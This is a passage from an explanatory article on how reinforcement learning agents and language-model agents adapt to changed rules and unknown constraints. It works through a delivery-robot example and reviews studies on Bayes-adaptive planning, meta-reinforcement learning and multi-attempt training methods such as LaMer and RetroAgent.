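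Percentage changes can also hide how well people and DQN were playing. People improved at Pong from −15 to −12, but that is still a heavy defeat and only three points better than DQN after its score collapsed. In Space Invaders, DQN lost most of its score when the shields moved, but it still scored 475, compared with the human average of 287.

The study tested zero-shot performance, meaning performance in a changed environment before any learning there. The agents performed very poorly after many small changes, even when the new version was easier for a person. The study does not show how quickly they adapt, because it gave them no chance to do so. A closer comparison with people would let the agents learn from the variation for 15 minutes too. At the Atari's normal 60 frames per second, that is about 54,000 frames, whereas the 200 million frames of their original training amount to about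 39 days of continuous play.

### The same kind of network can learn the new version

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues tested on a smaller scale whether the networks are too limited for the changed games. They trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on an original game and measured them on a variation, then trained fresh PPO agents for just as long on the variation itself.

In one variation of Boxing, the agent can punch with only one of its two arms. This makes the game harder, and the few people who played it also did worse, dropping from 0.6 to −12.8. PPO trained on ordinary Boxing scored 91 in the ordinary game and 2 with one arm, while PPO trained with one arm from the start scored 82 with one arm. In Pong with a motionless opponent, the agent trained on the original game scored −13 and the one trained on the variation scored 18. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, the corresponding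 scores were 456 and 2,228.

Training on the variation gave a higher score in seven of nine cases. In those seven, the network could represent a much better policy than the one learned on the original game, so the new version was not beyond this kind of agent. The result does not show that one network could play both versions well, because each agent trained on only one.

The two exceptions were Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without enemies. PPO scored zero on both even after training on them, while people did far better than on the originals. PPO struggled to find any reward to learn from in these versions. In Kangaroo, with no monkeys to punch, an untrained agent has to climb a long way by luck before it earns a point. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies and also let the agent start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, it learned to reach her. So in Kangaroo,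 too, the agent was limited by its experience rather than the size of its network.

### Recovery after a sudden change

*NovGrid* (2022) introduced a test environment for measuring how long an agent needs to adapt if it keeps learning after a rule change. The agent has to reach a goal in a grid of squares with keys, doors and lava, and at some point a rule changes without warning.

Balloch's 2024 dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, measures several aspects of how an agent responds to a change. Resilience is the gap between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards without adaptation, which is close to what the Atari studies measured. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent needs to reach 95% of its best performance under the new rules. The dissertation also classifies changes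 by how they affect the length of the best solution. A barrier lengthens it, a shortcut shortens it, and a "delta" change leaves it the same.

Balloch tested plain PPO and ten versions of it with different exploration methods, which make an agent try actions it would not otherwise choose. In the simplest delta change, a door that first opens with a yellow key later opens only with a blue one. Plain PPO needed an average of 1.5 million steps to recover, which would be 3,000 attempts if each lasted 500 steps. The fastest version, which adds random noise to the network's weights, needed just under a million steps.

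Training has made the agent very good at going straight to the yellow key. It carries the key to the door, the door stays shut, and the episode ends without reward. Nothing in that result points to the blue key, so the agent has to pick it up by chance, take it to the door and go on to the goal before it has a success to learn from. Its habit of fetching the yellow key makes this less likely.

Barriers produced much larger differences between methods. When lava that had been safe became deadly, plain PPO took 2.6 million steps to recover. A version that rewards the agent for visiting varied states took 0.9 million, and one driven by a form of curiosity took 7.6 million. Balloch suggests that this kind of curiosity can steer an agent away from a change because it directs the agent toward the effects of its own actions. He concludes that adapting to a severe barrier is close to learning two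 separate tasks from scratch.

These averages are favourable to the agents because they include only runs in which the agent mastered both the old task and the new one, leaving out agents that never recovered. They also come from small simulated worlds and one family of algorithms, so the 1.5 million steps can't be used to estimate how long a warehouse robot or an Atari agent would take. They do show that an agent can keep learning throughout and still take a very long time to adapt to a small change.

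In the opposite change, where deadly lava becomes safe to cross, an agent can appear to recover quickly without changing its route. Six of the eleven agents have exactly the same average recovery time, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. They probably passed the 95% mark at the first measurement, because their old route round the lava still worked almost as well. Some of the agents never found the shorter route across. A new barrier lowers the agent's reward, which gives it something to correct, but when a constraint disappears, an agent that has learned to avoid it may keep doing so indefinitely, just as the delivery robot could keep taking the long way round door 7 for years after the fine had ended.

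## What would an ideal agent do when it meets an unknown constraint?

A robot that keeps taking the long way round door 7 after the fine has ended never learns that it has ended. Going through the door once would settle the question, but the robot would be fined if the fine still applies. Whether it should try depends on how likely it is that the fine has ended, how much using the door saves, and how many trips the robot has left. An ideal agent would weigh these factors before every trip, and mathematicians worked out how to do this in the middle of the last century.

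### A belief that changes with every bill

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process describes an agent that knows its environment is one of several candidates but doesn't know which. The agent gives each candidate θ a probability b(θ), and researchers call the whole set of probabilities its belief. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

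b′(θ) ∝ P(r, s′ | s, a, θ) × b(θ).

The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. A candidate gains probability if it made the observation more likely than the other candidates did.

In the sixteen-door problem, θ is the door that carries the fine, and each door starts with probability 1/16. Suppose the robot makes a delivery through doors 1 to 8 and receives no fine. It would have been fined if θ were one of those doors, so their probabilities drop to zero and the other eight rise to 1/8 each. If the billing office forgets one fine in five, doors 1 to 8 keep a combined probability of 1/6 after the same trip, and the robot may have to test some of them again.

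The agent also plans ahead with its belief. It treats the physical state and the belief as a single larger state, called a hyperstate, whose value is

V(s, b) = max E[r + γV(s′, b′)],

where the maximum runs over the available actions and the average over everything the agent is unsure of. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal. Since the updated belief b′ appears inside the formula, an action that earns little now can still be the best one if it leads to a belief from which the agent earns more later. The agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, credit Bellman and Kalaba with the earliest version of the idea, in 1959.

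Suppose door 7 saves the robot 3 points a trip, the fine was 5 points, and the robot gives a 20% chance that the fine has ended. On a single trip the door is a bad bet, because 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1. But with n trips left, one test leads either to a saving of 3 points on every trip or to a single loss of 2 points. The average gain is

0.2 × 3n − 0.8 × 2 = 0.6n − 1.6.

This is positive if the robot has at least three trips left, and it is 58 points with 100 trips left. Even if the chance were only 1%, the test would be worth making with more than 66 trips left.

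The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing agent that brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is. This makes its first race slower than it would be if the agent already knew the track. For the same reason, a Bayes-optimal agent tends to get less reward than one that knew the rules from the start. The Bayes-optimal agent is the fairer standard for judging how many fines a robot should have paid.

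### Four trips or eight

Each trip in the sixteen-door problem has two possible results, a fine or no fine. The robot learns most when both are equally likely, so it should choose a route through half of the doors that are still candidates:

16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The robot identifies the door in four trips. No plan can guarantee an answer in three, because three trips have only 2³ = 8 possible patterns of fines and there are 16 doors. Each trip has an even chance of a fine, so the robot gets two fines on average.

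If the robot tests one door at a time instead, it finds the first door in its order after one trip, the second after two, and so on. The fifteenth trip settles the matter whichever of the last two doors carries the fine. The average is

(1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15) / 16 = 135/16 ≈ 8.4 trips.

Computer scientists call this kind of search the optimal decision tree problem. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) analyses the simple rule of picking the test that eliminates the most candidates on average per unit of cost. At the start, a route through eight doors eliminates 8 candidates on average, and a route through one door eliminates only 1.9. If all tests cost the same, the rule therefore leads to halving the candidates.

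The robot's tests do not all cost the same, because some end in a fine. Testing one door at a time takes longer but never leads to more than one fine. The robot can also test the doors in groups of four until it knows which group contains the fined door, then test that group one door at a time.

| Plan | Average trips | Most trips | Average fines | Most fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the remaining doors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
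| Groups of four, then single doors | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One door at a time | 8.4 | 15 | 0.94 | 1 |

If each test trip takes time worth one point, halving loses the fewest points of these plans when the fine is below 1 point. Testing groups of four doors is best for fines between 1 and 7 points, and testing single doors is best above 7 points.

The robot may not need to identify the door. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future return. If the robot can make all its deliveries through doors 1 to 8, and it isn't fined on its first trip through them, it can keep using them without learning which of the others to avoid. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) covers a version of the search that stops once few enough candidates remain.

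Earlier experience can shorten the search without giving the answer. Suppose the robot has learned in other buildings that new fines usually appear on the busiest door, so it gives that door a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other fifteen. It should then test only the busiest door on its first trip, and it will need about three trips on average instead of four.

### When the fine is not on any door

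All this assumes that the true environment is among the candidates. Arumugam and Singh state this assumption, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a similar condition a "grain of truth". If the true environment is not among the candidates, an agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become certain of something false.

Suppose the fine applies to every trip after 5 p.m., whichever doors the robot uses, and the robot does its testing in the morning. It goes through doors 1 to 8, then 9 to 12, then 13 and 14, then 15, and never receives a fine. It concludes that door 16 must carry the fine, without ever having used it. It then avoids door 16, which is harmless, and pays the fine every evening. The first evening fine has zero probability under the robot's only remaining hypothesis, so updating on it with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

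The robot could reserve some probability for explanations that don't involve a particular door. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the fine has nothing to do with any particular door and wouldn't occur in the morning. Four trips without a fine raise that chance to 14%. A morning trip through door 16 without a fine would then rule out the last door. The robot still wouldn't know about the 5 p.m. rule, but it would know to look for another kind of explanation. If nobody has announced a fine, the robot also needs to start with some probability that the rules have changed.

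Considering every possibility from the start makes the search slower. If any combination of the 16 doors could carry a fine, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hypotheses. If all are equally likely, the robot needs 16 trips, as many as it would take to test every door separately. It could finish in four only because it knew that exactly one door carried a fine.

Now suppose that one of the doors opens onto an empty lift shaft, and the robot can't see which. Halving would destroy the robot on its first trip with probability 1/2. If the robot keeps testing until it has identified the door, it will be destroyed in 15 cases out of 16, whatever order it uses, because it survives only if the dangerous door is the last one left.

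An ideal agent would therefore not try to find the dangerous door. It might risk a single door, with a 1/16 chance of falling, and use only that one afterwards. If deliveries are worth too little to justify even this risk, it should stay where it is and wait for somebody to mark the shaft. (Researchers have developed separate methods for staying within safety limits while an agent learns them.)

### Repeating the same wrong guess

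The same reasoning applies to agents that meet a new game level or building after training. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observations don't fully reveal the state. Usually something physical is hidden, such as what lies behind a wall. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training has the same effect even when nothing is hidden, because many different environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

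They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP. Each episode takes place in a single environment, drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, in proportion to their probabilities. The agent isn't told which one it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. But a robot that has seen too few maps may misread new ones, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows.

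To test the idea, the researchers turned an image-recognition task into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to choose its category from ten options. It loses a point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new ones, it either guessed right the first time or gave the same wrong answer at every step. The picture stays the same, so a deterministic policy that takes only the picture as input has to repeat its choice. Training also gave the agent no reason to learn a second guess, since the best policy on the training pictures is to guess right the first time.

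Two simple changes improved the test score without affecting training performance. One version guessed at random after its first mistake. The other worked by elimination, trying categories from most to least likely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that elimination is the Bayes-optimal strategy.

Suppose an agent gives a picture a 64% chance of being a trainer and a 36% chance of being an ankle boot. If it always answers "trainer", it makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 mistakes on average. If it rules out each answer that proves wrong, it makes 0.36. An agent without memory can't rule answers out, but it can guess at random. Its random guesses work best in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 0.8 to 0.6, which leads to about one mistake on average.

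Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not solve the problem, because the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. General-purpose methods for adding randomness ignore this. Imagine a path with ten forks, where the goal is at either the far left or the far right. A good policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it reaches the goal on half its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, its success rate falls to 19%.

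Ghosh and colleagues then built a practical approximation called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. Where the training data are ambiguous, the four may learn to act differently. LEEP combines them by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. During training, it also penalises each policy for departing from the combined one.

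The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, using 200 levels for training. On new levels, it clearly beat PPO in three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and equalled it in BigFish. When they trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended below a random policy, while LEEP did not. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP. The researchers chose these games because earlier agents did much worse on their new levels than on their training levels, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. LEEP makes an agent less likely to get stuck, but its policies have no memory, so the agent still can't use the result of one attempt to choose the next, as elimination requires.

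*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models that solve mathematics problems. A model could in principle get the full training reward by memorising the answers, so ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will learn to go back and try something else. If four answers are equally likely, a model that always gives the same one succeeds a quarter of the time, while a model that eliminates wrong answers eventually succeeds every time. This comparison assumes that the model is told when an answer is wrong. In normal use nobody marks its attempts, so a model trained with the paper's method must learn to assess its own progress. Models trained this way used up to 50% fewer tokens than models trained with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, and did better on several mathematics tests.

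### Five requirements for quick adaptation

An agent needs five things to work out a new constraint quickly, and if it lacks any of them, it may incur penalties it could have avoided.

1. A hypothesis space that contains the constraint. A robot that considers only doors can't discover a fine that depends on the time of day.

2. Evidence that separates the hypotheses. If a corridor forces the robot to use doors 3 and 4 together, its fines will never show which of the two is responsible. A prohibition may produce no evidence at all unless somebody announces it.

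3. A reason to pay for tests. If the robot's designers score each trip separately, it should never retry door 7 at a 20% chance that the fine has ended, because the benefit comes only on later trips.

4. Memory of the results. One of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs uses a choice between doing nothing, which earns zero, and two risky actions. One of these earns 1 point and the other costs 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, trying either loses half a point on average every time, so the best policy is to do nothing for ever. With memory, a single try shows which action is good, and the agent can earn a point on every later step. Memory therefore also affects whether a test is worth making.

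5. A way to turn the conclusion into new behaviour. The Q-learning robot lacked this, which is why it paid six fines at door 7 before it switched. A robot that writes "door 7 carries a fine" in its log but plans its route from the old estimates has the same problem.

The number of fines doesn't show which of these is missing, but a few interventions can help identify it. If engineers tell the robot that door 7 carries a fine and it still goes through, it has failed to act on the information. If the fines stop only when engineers give it a log of its earlier trips, it probably lacked memory. If it has a complete log but always takes the same route, it may have no reason to try others.

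### Why agents only approximate the ideal

An exact solution to the sixteen-door problem is easy to compute because the belief is just a list of the doors still under suspicion. There are only 65,535 such lists, and doors with the same history are interchangeable. In most problems, an exact planner has to consider every belief that its future observations might produce. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of reachable hyperstates for an agent that is learning how its actions change the state. If any state can follow any other, that number is |S|ᵗ after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. With 100 physical states and 10 steps, it is 10²⁰.

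Exact planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), one obstacle is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A planner can use a grid of beliefs instead, but the size of a fine enough grid grows exponentially with the number of states the agent might be in. Even if the agent only has to find one fined door, finding the lowest-cost sequence of tests is NP-hard in general when the floor plan restricts the routes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. According to *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019), it is NP-hard even to guarantee a plan that costs less than four times the optimum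 when all the hypotheses are equally likely.

These results concern the worst case, and some problems have structure that makes them easier. Dobson and colleagues give a much faster approximate method for problems where an agent can guess the hidden state from a single observation with at least some fixed probability of being right. The sixteen-door problem qualifies because even a blind guess is right one time in 16. With 65,536 hypotheses, a blind guess would almost never be right, so their guarantee would have little practical value.

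Sampling can also approximate the ideal. With the method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012), the robot would pick a door at random according to its belief about which one carries the fine, then simulate future trips as if that door did. It would repeat this many times and choose the route with the best average result. With enough simulations, the choice approaches the Bayes-optimal one. In a standard maze test with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, the method scored 965, against 818 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

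The robot still needs a list of possible environments and a sensible starting belief. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) explains that learning these from experience can take an impractical amount of data in the worst case. Learning can become easier if the agent finds out after each episode which environment it was in. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes methods that don't require writing out the list. They train a network on many related tasks until its internal state works as an approximate belief.

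## Can an agent learn in advance how to adapt?

If the delivery robot trains in enough buildings, with the fine on a different door each time, it can learn how to search for the door that carries the fine. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one.

### Ten trips with one memory

Training repeats a short cycle. A program picks a building and puts the fine on a random door. The robot makes, say, ten trips there and keeps its memory from one trip to the next. The training algorithm adds up the points from all ten trips and adjusts the weights so that high totals become more likely. Then the program clears the robot's memory and picks another building and another door. If Gₙ is the return from trip n, training maximises

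E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G₁₀],

where the average also covers the choice of building and door.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also train on many buildings, but it typically scores each trip separately and carries no memory into the next. Suppose every trip requires going through any eight doors. A robot without memory has an even chance of a fine on every trip, whichever eight it takes, so it pays five fines in ten trips on average. A robot with memory can start with doors 1 to 8 and switch to the other eight if it is fined. It pays one fine in half the buildings and none in the rest, an average of 0.5 fines per building.

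The weights can store the habit of switching doors after a fine, which works in every building. Storing which door carries the fine isn't useful, because that door changes from building to building.

### Starting weights, memory and explicit guesses

One way to build this kind of learning is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML prepares an agent to change its weights quickly. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an inner loop inside an outer loop. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on a single task i to get new weights θᵢ′. The outer loop measures the error Lᵢ(θᵢ′) that remains after those steps and adjusts θ to reduce the average error across tasks.

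The best starting point for later learning can be far from the best policy to use immediately. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its error is ½θ² on task A and 2(θ − 1)² on task B. Training on both tasks together leads to θ = 0.8, close to the best value for B. But a gradient step of size 0.2 covers four fifths of the distance to the best value on B and only one fifth on A. MAML therefore starts at θ = 0.2, closer to the best value for A, the task that takes longer to learn. After one step, the two errors add up to 0.064, compared with 0.208 when starting from θ = 0.8.

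RL², which dates from 2016, adapts without changing the weights. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an attempt to put a learning rule inside a recurrent network. At each step the network combines its previous internal state with the newest observation and with its last action and reward:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

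The robot keeps h between trips in the same building. A fine affects the value of h, and with a different h the trained weights produce a different route. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do the same by using the record of past steps directly instead of compressing it into h.

Algorithm distillation also adapts with fixed weights, but it learns by imitation. Engineers let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm master many tasks and save its whole history on each. They then train a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the actions improve over each history, the transformer should keep improving when it reads its own history in a new task. Training doesn't directly reward the transformer for searching less than the original algorithm did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement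 Learning*, also found that its returns sometimes dropped sharply during use. They trained the network to predict its expected return and add the prediction to its context, which raised the average return in one set of mazes from 0.87 to 0.90.

Other methods infer the hidden feature of the task explicitly. In PEARL, an encoder network turns recent experience into a probability distribution over a task variable, a short list of numbers that might come to stand for "door 7". The policy then acts on a sample from this distribution. VariBAD, which Zintgraf and others published in 2019, trains its encoder by having a second network predict rewards and next states from the task variable. It gives the policy the full distribution, including its uncertainty. A robot that acts on the sampled guess "door 7" will avoid that door, while a robot given the full distribution can plan a test when 16 doors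 are still possible.

### A century of practice for a few minutes of adaptation

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) showed what the memory approach could do with enough training. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D rooms full of coloured objects. Each task had a goal and a set of rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they came close together, and a purple cube would appear. Some tasks hid part or all of the rules, so the agent had to find out which objects to combine. A wrong combination could use up an object it needed.

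Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The room then reset, but the agent kept its memory. In training, the agent had up to six attempts per task. The researchers drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks and trained the main agent for 100 billion steps, more than a century of simulated play.

With its weights fixed, AdA did better with more attempts on over 80% of new tasks. In one task, it spent its first attempt or two trying different pairs of objects, and later went straight to the right pair. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

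They also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also scaled AdA's and the players' scores by the best score each had achieved. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in the training tasks.

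The scores count only the last attempt. That is enough to measure whether an agent eventually works out a task, but a robot that paid a fine on every trip except the last would still get a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't show how close AdA came to the ideal searcher, which also tries to limit the reward it loses while searching.

When the researchers varied AdA's design, only attention, a mechanism for looking back at stored experience, turned out to be essential for adaptation. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, while one with attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Choosing training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random. A larger pool of tasks helped too, particularly on the tasks where the agent did worst. The largest network did worse than a much smaller one when it trained from scratch,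 and overtook it only after an initial period of imitating a small trained agent. (Bauer and colleagues ran each of these comparisons from a single random start, because they had seen little variation between runs.)

The number of attempts in training also mattered. An agent trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 tries. Another, trained with up to 24 attempts and given a longer memory, kept improving for more than half an hour.

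### Plain fine-tuning did as well on unfamiliar tasks

Mandi and colleagues doubted that meta-learning was worth the trouble. They argued that researchers had mostly tested it on variations of one task, such as running forwards or backwards, and they wanted to test it on tasks that were really different. They compared it with a simple alternative, in which they trained one policy on all the training tasks together and then fine-tuned it on the new task with the same algorithm.

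They compared fine-tuning with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, and with RL² and PEARL where the algorithm allowed it. In the game CoinRun, they trained agents on up to 10,000 levels and tested them on 20 new ones. The fine-tuned policy learned fastest and ended with the best score. Reptile did less well, and RL² did not improve over 2 million steps. With a simulated robot arm, they trained on ten tasks and tested on an eleventh. Fine-tuning matched Reptile and clearly beat PEARL. On five Atari games that the agents had never played, PEARL again failed to adapt. Results for the other methods varied by game, and an agent trained from scratch was competitive with all of them.

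The objection also applies to simpler changes. Mandi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same method did about as well as meta-learning on variations of a single task. A year later, Patacchiola and colleagues trained a policy in one simulated environment. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of another policy that had mastered a changed version, for example with different limb lengths. With a medium or large number of recordings, this was competitive with meta-learning, which needs many environments to train on. But the recordings showed the agent what to do, so it didn't have to discover what had changed.

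These results make it hard to claim that adaptation in general needs special training. An agent that can recognise a new task at sight and practise it for a long time may do just as well with broad pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. But Mandi and colleagues assumed that a single observation is enough to tell any two tasks apart, as with Pong and Breakout. The sixteen-door problem violates this assumption, because a building where door 7 carries the fine looks exactly like one where door 12 does. A policy that ignores its history therefore can't tell which door carries the fine in a new building, however many buildings it trained in.

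The amount of practice also differs enormously. Fine-tuning took 100,000 steps on each Atari game and 2 million on each CoinRun level, about as many as Balloch's agents needed to switch from a yellow key to a blue one. AdA's 13 attempts took at most 3,900 steps in total. Fine-tuning is the simpler choice for an operator who can run 2 million steps, but a robot whose mistakes cause damage can't adapt that way.

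Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL failed because their tasks looked so different that the agent could always see which one it had, and so never needed to learn from its experience within the task. They also admit that ten training tasks may be too few. AdA's results suggest that RL² may also have failed on CoinRun because that version used a recurrent network without attention. But Bauer and colleagues didn't compare AdA with pretraining and fine-tuning under an equal budget, so they didn't answer the objection directly.

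### Training a language model to use its next attempt

Language models can already read a history and respond to it, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives them little practice in using one attempt to improve the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced LaMer, a training method that provides this practice. A model gets up to three attempts at a task, each starting from the same position. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan, which go into its context for the next attempt. Training also rewards the reflection according to how well that next attempt goes.

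The method maximises

E[G₁ + γG₂ + γ²G₃],

where γ sets how much later attempts count. We can see its effect on the robot that gives a 20% chance that the fine on door 7 has ended. Testing the door costs it one point on average on the first trip and gains 0.6 points on each later one. With three trips left, the test is worth

−1 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ².

At γ = 0.6 this is −0.42, so the robot should leave the door alone, but at γ = 0.9 it is just above zero. In LaMer's experiments, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for WebShop, a simulated online shop. MineSweeper, a game about locating hidden mines, benefited from 0.9.

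Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to compare LaMer with several ordinary methods, of which GiGPO was the strongest. Both approaches used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it can't run successive attempts in parallel. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GiGPO, one try | GiGPO, three tries | GiGPO with memory, three tries | LaMer, one try | LaMer, three tries |
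|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat GiGPO by 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two.) GiGPO normally had no access to its earlier attempts. When the researchers gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, LaMer's lead fell to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, but grew slightly to 15.1 on WebShop. These figures are a fairer measure of what the training adds, because both agents could read about their failures. LaMer did worse than GiGPO on its first attempt at MineSweeper and WebShop, as one might expect of an agent that uses early attempts to explore.

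The form of the memory mattered on Sokoban. An agent trained with only its reflections in memory solved 56.4% of the puzzles, while one trained with only the raw record of its moves solved 34.8%, fewer than GiGPO solved without any memory.

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) has the model reflect on its attempt and estimate how much of the task it completed. The model earns a bonus if this estimate exceeds its best average success rate so far on the same task. If that rate is 0.4 and the model finds the right shoes in the wrong size, it might rate its progress at 0.6 and earn a bonus of 0.2. Once the rate reaches 0.7, the same partial success earns no bonus. The model also writes down lessons and retrieves them for similar tasks, choosing by relevance and past usefulness, with some preference for lessons it has rarely used. Unlike LaMer, *RetroAgent* doesn't train on the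 total reward over several attempts.

The agent trained to reflect in this way solved 82.3% of WebShop tasks on the first try and 99.0% within three. When the same team ran LaMer with a different base model, it did worse than plain GRPO on WebShop (61.7% against 66.9%) and MineSweeper, but better on Sokoban. LaMer's advantage may depend on the model and training set-up, though its design also gives up some success on the first try.

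### Solving a task within three tries

An agent can succeed on a later try without having learned anything from the earlier ones. If it has the same chance p of solving every task and each try is independent, its success rate within three tries is

1 − (1 − p)³.

In the *RetroAgent* study, plain GRPO solved 66.9% of WebShop tasks on the first try, so this formula predicts 96.4% within three. It actually solved 97.1%, with no memory of earlier tries. RetroAgent solved 82.3% on the first try, for which the formula predicts 99.4%, slightly above the 99.0% it achieved. This is the improvement one would expect from a good agent that simply tries again. Removing RetroAgent's stored lessons at test time also did not change its three-try result. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had absorbed the lessons in training, which would explain its better first try but would not show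 that it learned between tries.

LaMer's 74.4% on MineSweeper is also below the 82.5% that the formula gives for its first-try rate. It may still have learned something between tries, because some boards are harder than others, and even an agent without memory would then fall short of the formula. Independent tries could have taken GiGPO from 52% to as much as 89%, but it reached only 55.1%, so it must have failed on mostly the same boards each time. It probably kept repeating its mistakes, like the clothing classifier of Ghosh and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts varied more than those of agents with ordinary training. That variety alone may explain some of LaMer's gain, although the effect of changing its memory suggests that it also uses what the memory contains.

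Even an agent that learns from its failures may not be inferring a new rule. The Sokoban prompt explains that the player can push boxes but not pull them, and the whole board is visible, so a failed attempt reveals a bad plan rather than a hidden constraint. MineSweeper is closer to the sixteen-door problem. The prompt states the rules, but the agent has to find three mines on a board of 36 squares, and the mines stay in the same places when it tries again, so it can learn where a known kind of danger lies. Researchers could check whether it does by counting how often an agent's second attempt hits the mine that ended its first. To test whether an agent can discover a new kind of danger, they would have to change a rule without announcing it.

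### What the training tasks must vary

All these methods need training tasks that vary in whatever will later change. If every training building had its fine on door 7, the robot would learn to avoid door 7 and have no need to use its memory. The difference must also be one the agent can discover only from experience. If a sign always marked the fined door, the robot could learn to read signs and ignore its bills, much as PEARL seems to have ignored its context when it could see which game it was playing.

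The training tasks don't have to include the exact task the agent will face. AdA's test tasks were all new to it. LaMer trained on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and was tested on two others. One of these was cooling an object and putting it away, and LaMer solved 81.0% of those tasks, compared with 58.1% for an agent with ordinary training. But it had already practised heating objects and putting them away, so most of the steps were familiar.

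Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of change to include in training, such as different cost budgets or altered rules in a computer terminal. If training varied only which door carried a fine, the robot did not need to track the time. It may never discover a fine that applies after 5 p.m., even if it is fined many times.

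## How can an agent infer a safety limit, and stay within it meanwhile?

A robot that learns where penalties apply by incurring them is already doing some of the damage the penalties are meant to prevent. If its owner limits the total penalty per trip, the robot has to stay within that limit on every trip, including its first in a new building.

How hard this is depends on what has changed. Suppose the robot already knows how many penalty points each door carries, and its owner cuts the budget for a trip from 5 points to 3. The robot can plan a new route from what it already knows. But if door 12 starts to carry a penalty that nobody has announced, knowing the budget doesn't help the robot find out which door has changed. Both cases can be called "adapting to a new constraint", so an agent that copes well with new budgets may seem better at discovering limits than it is.

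### A new budget for a familiar cost

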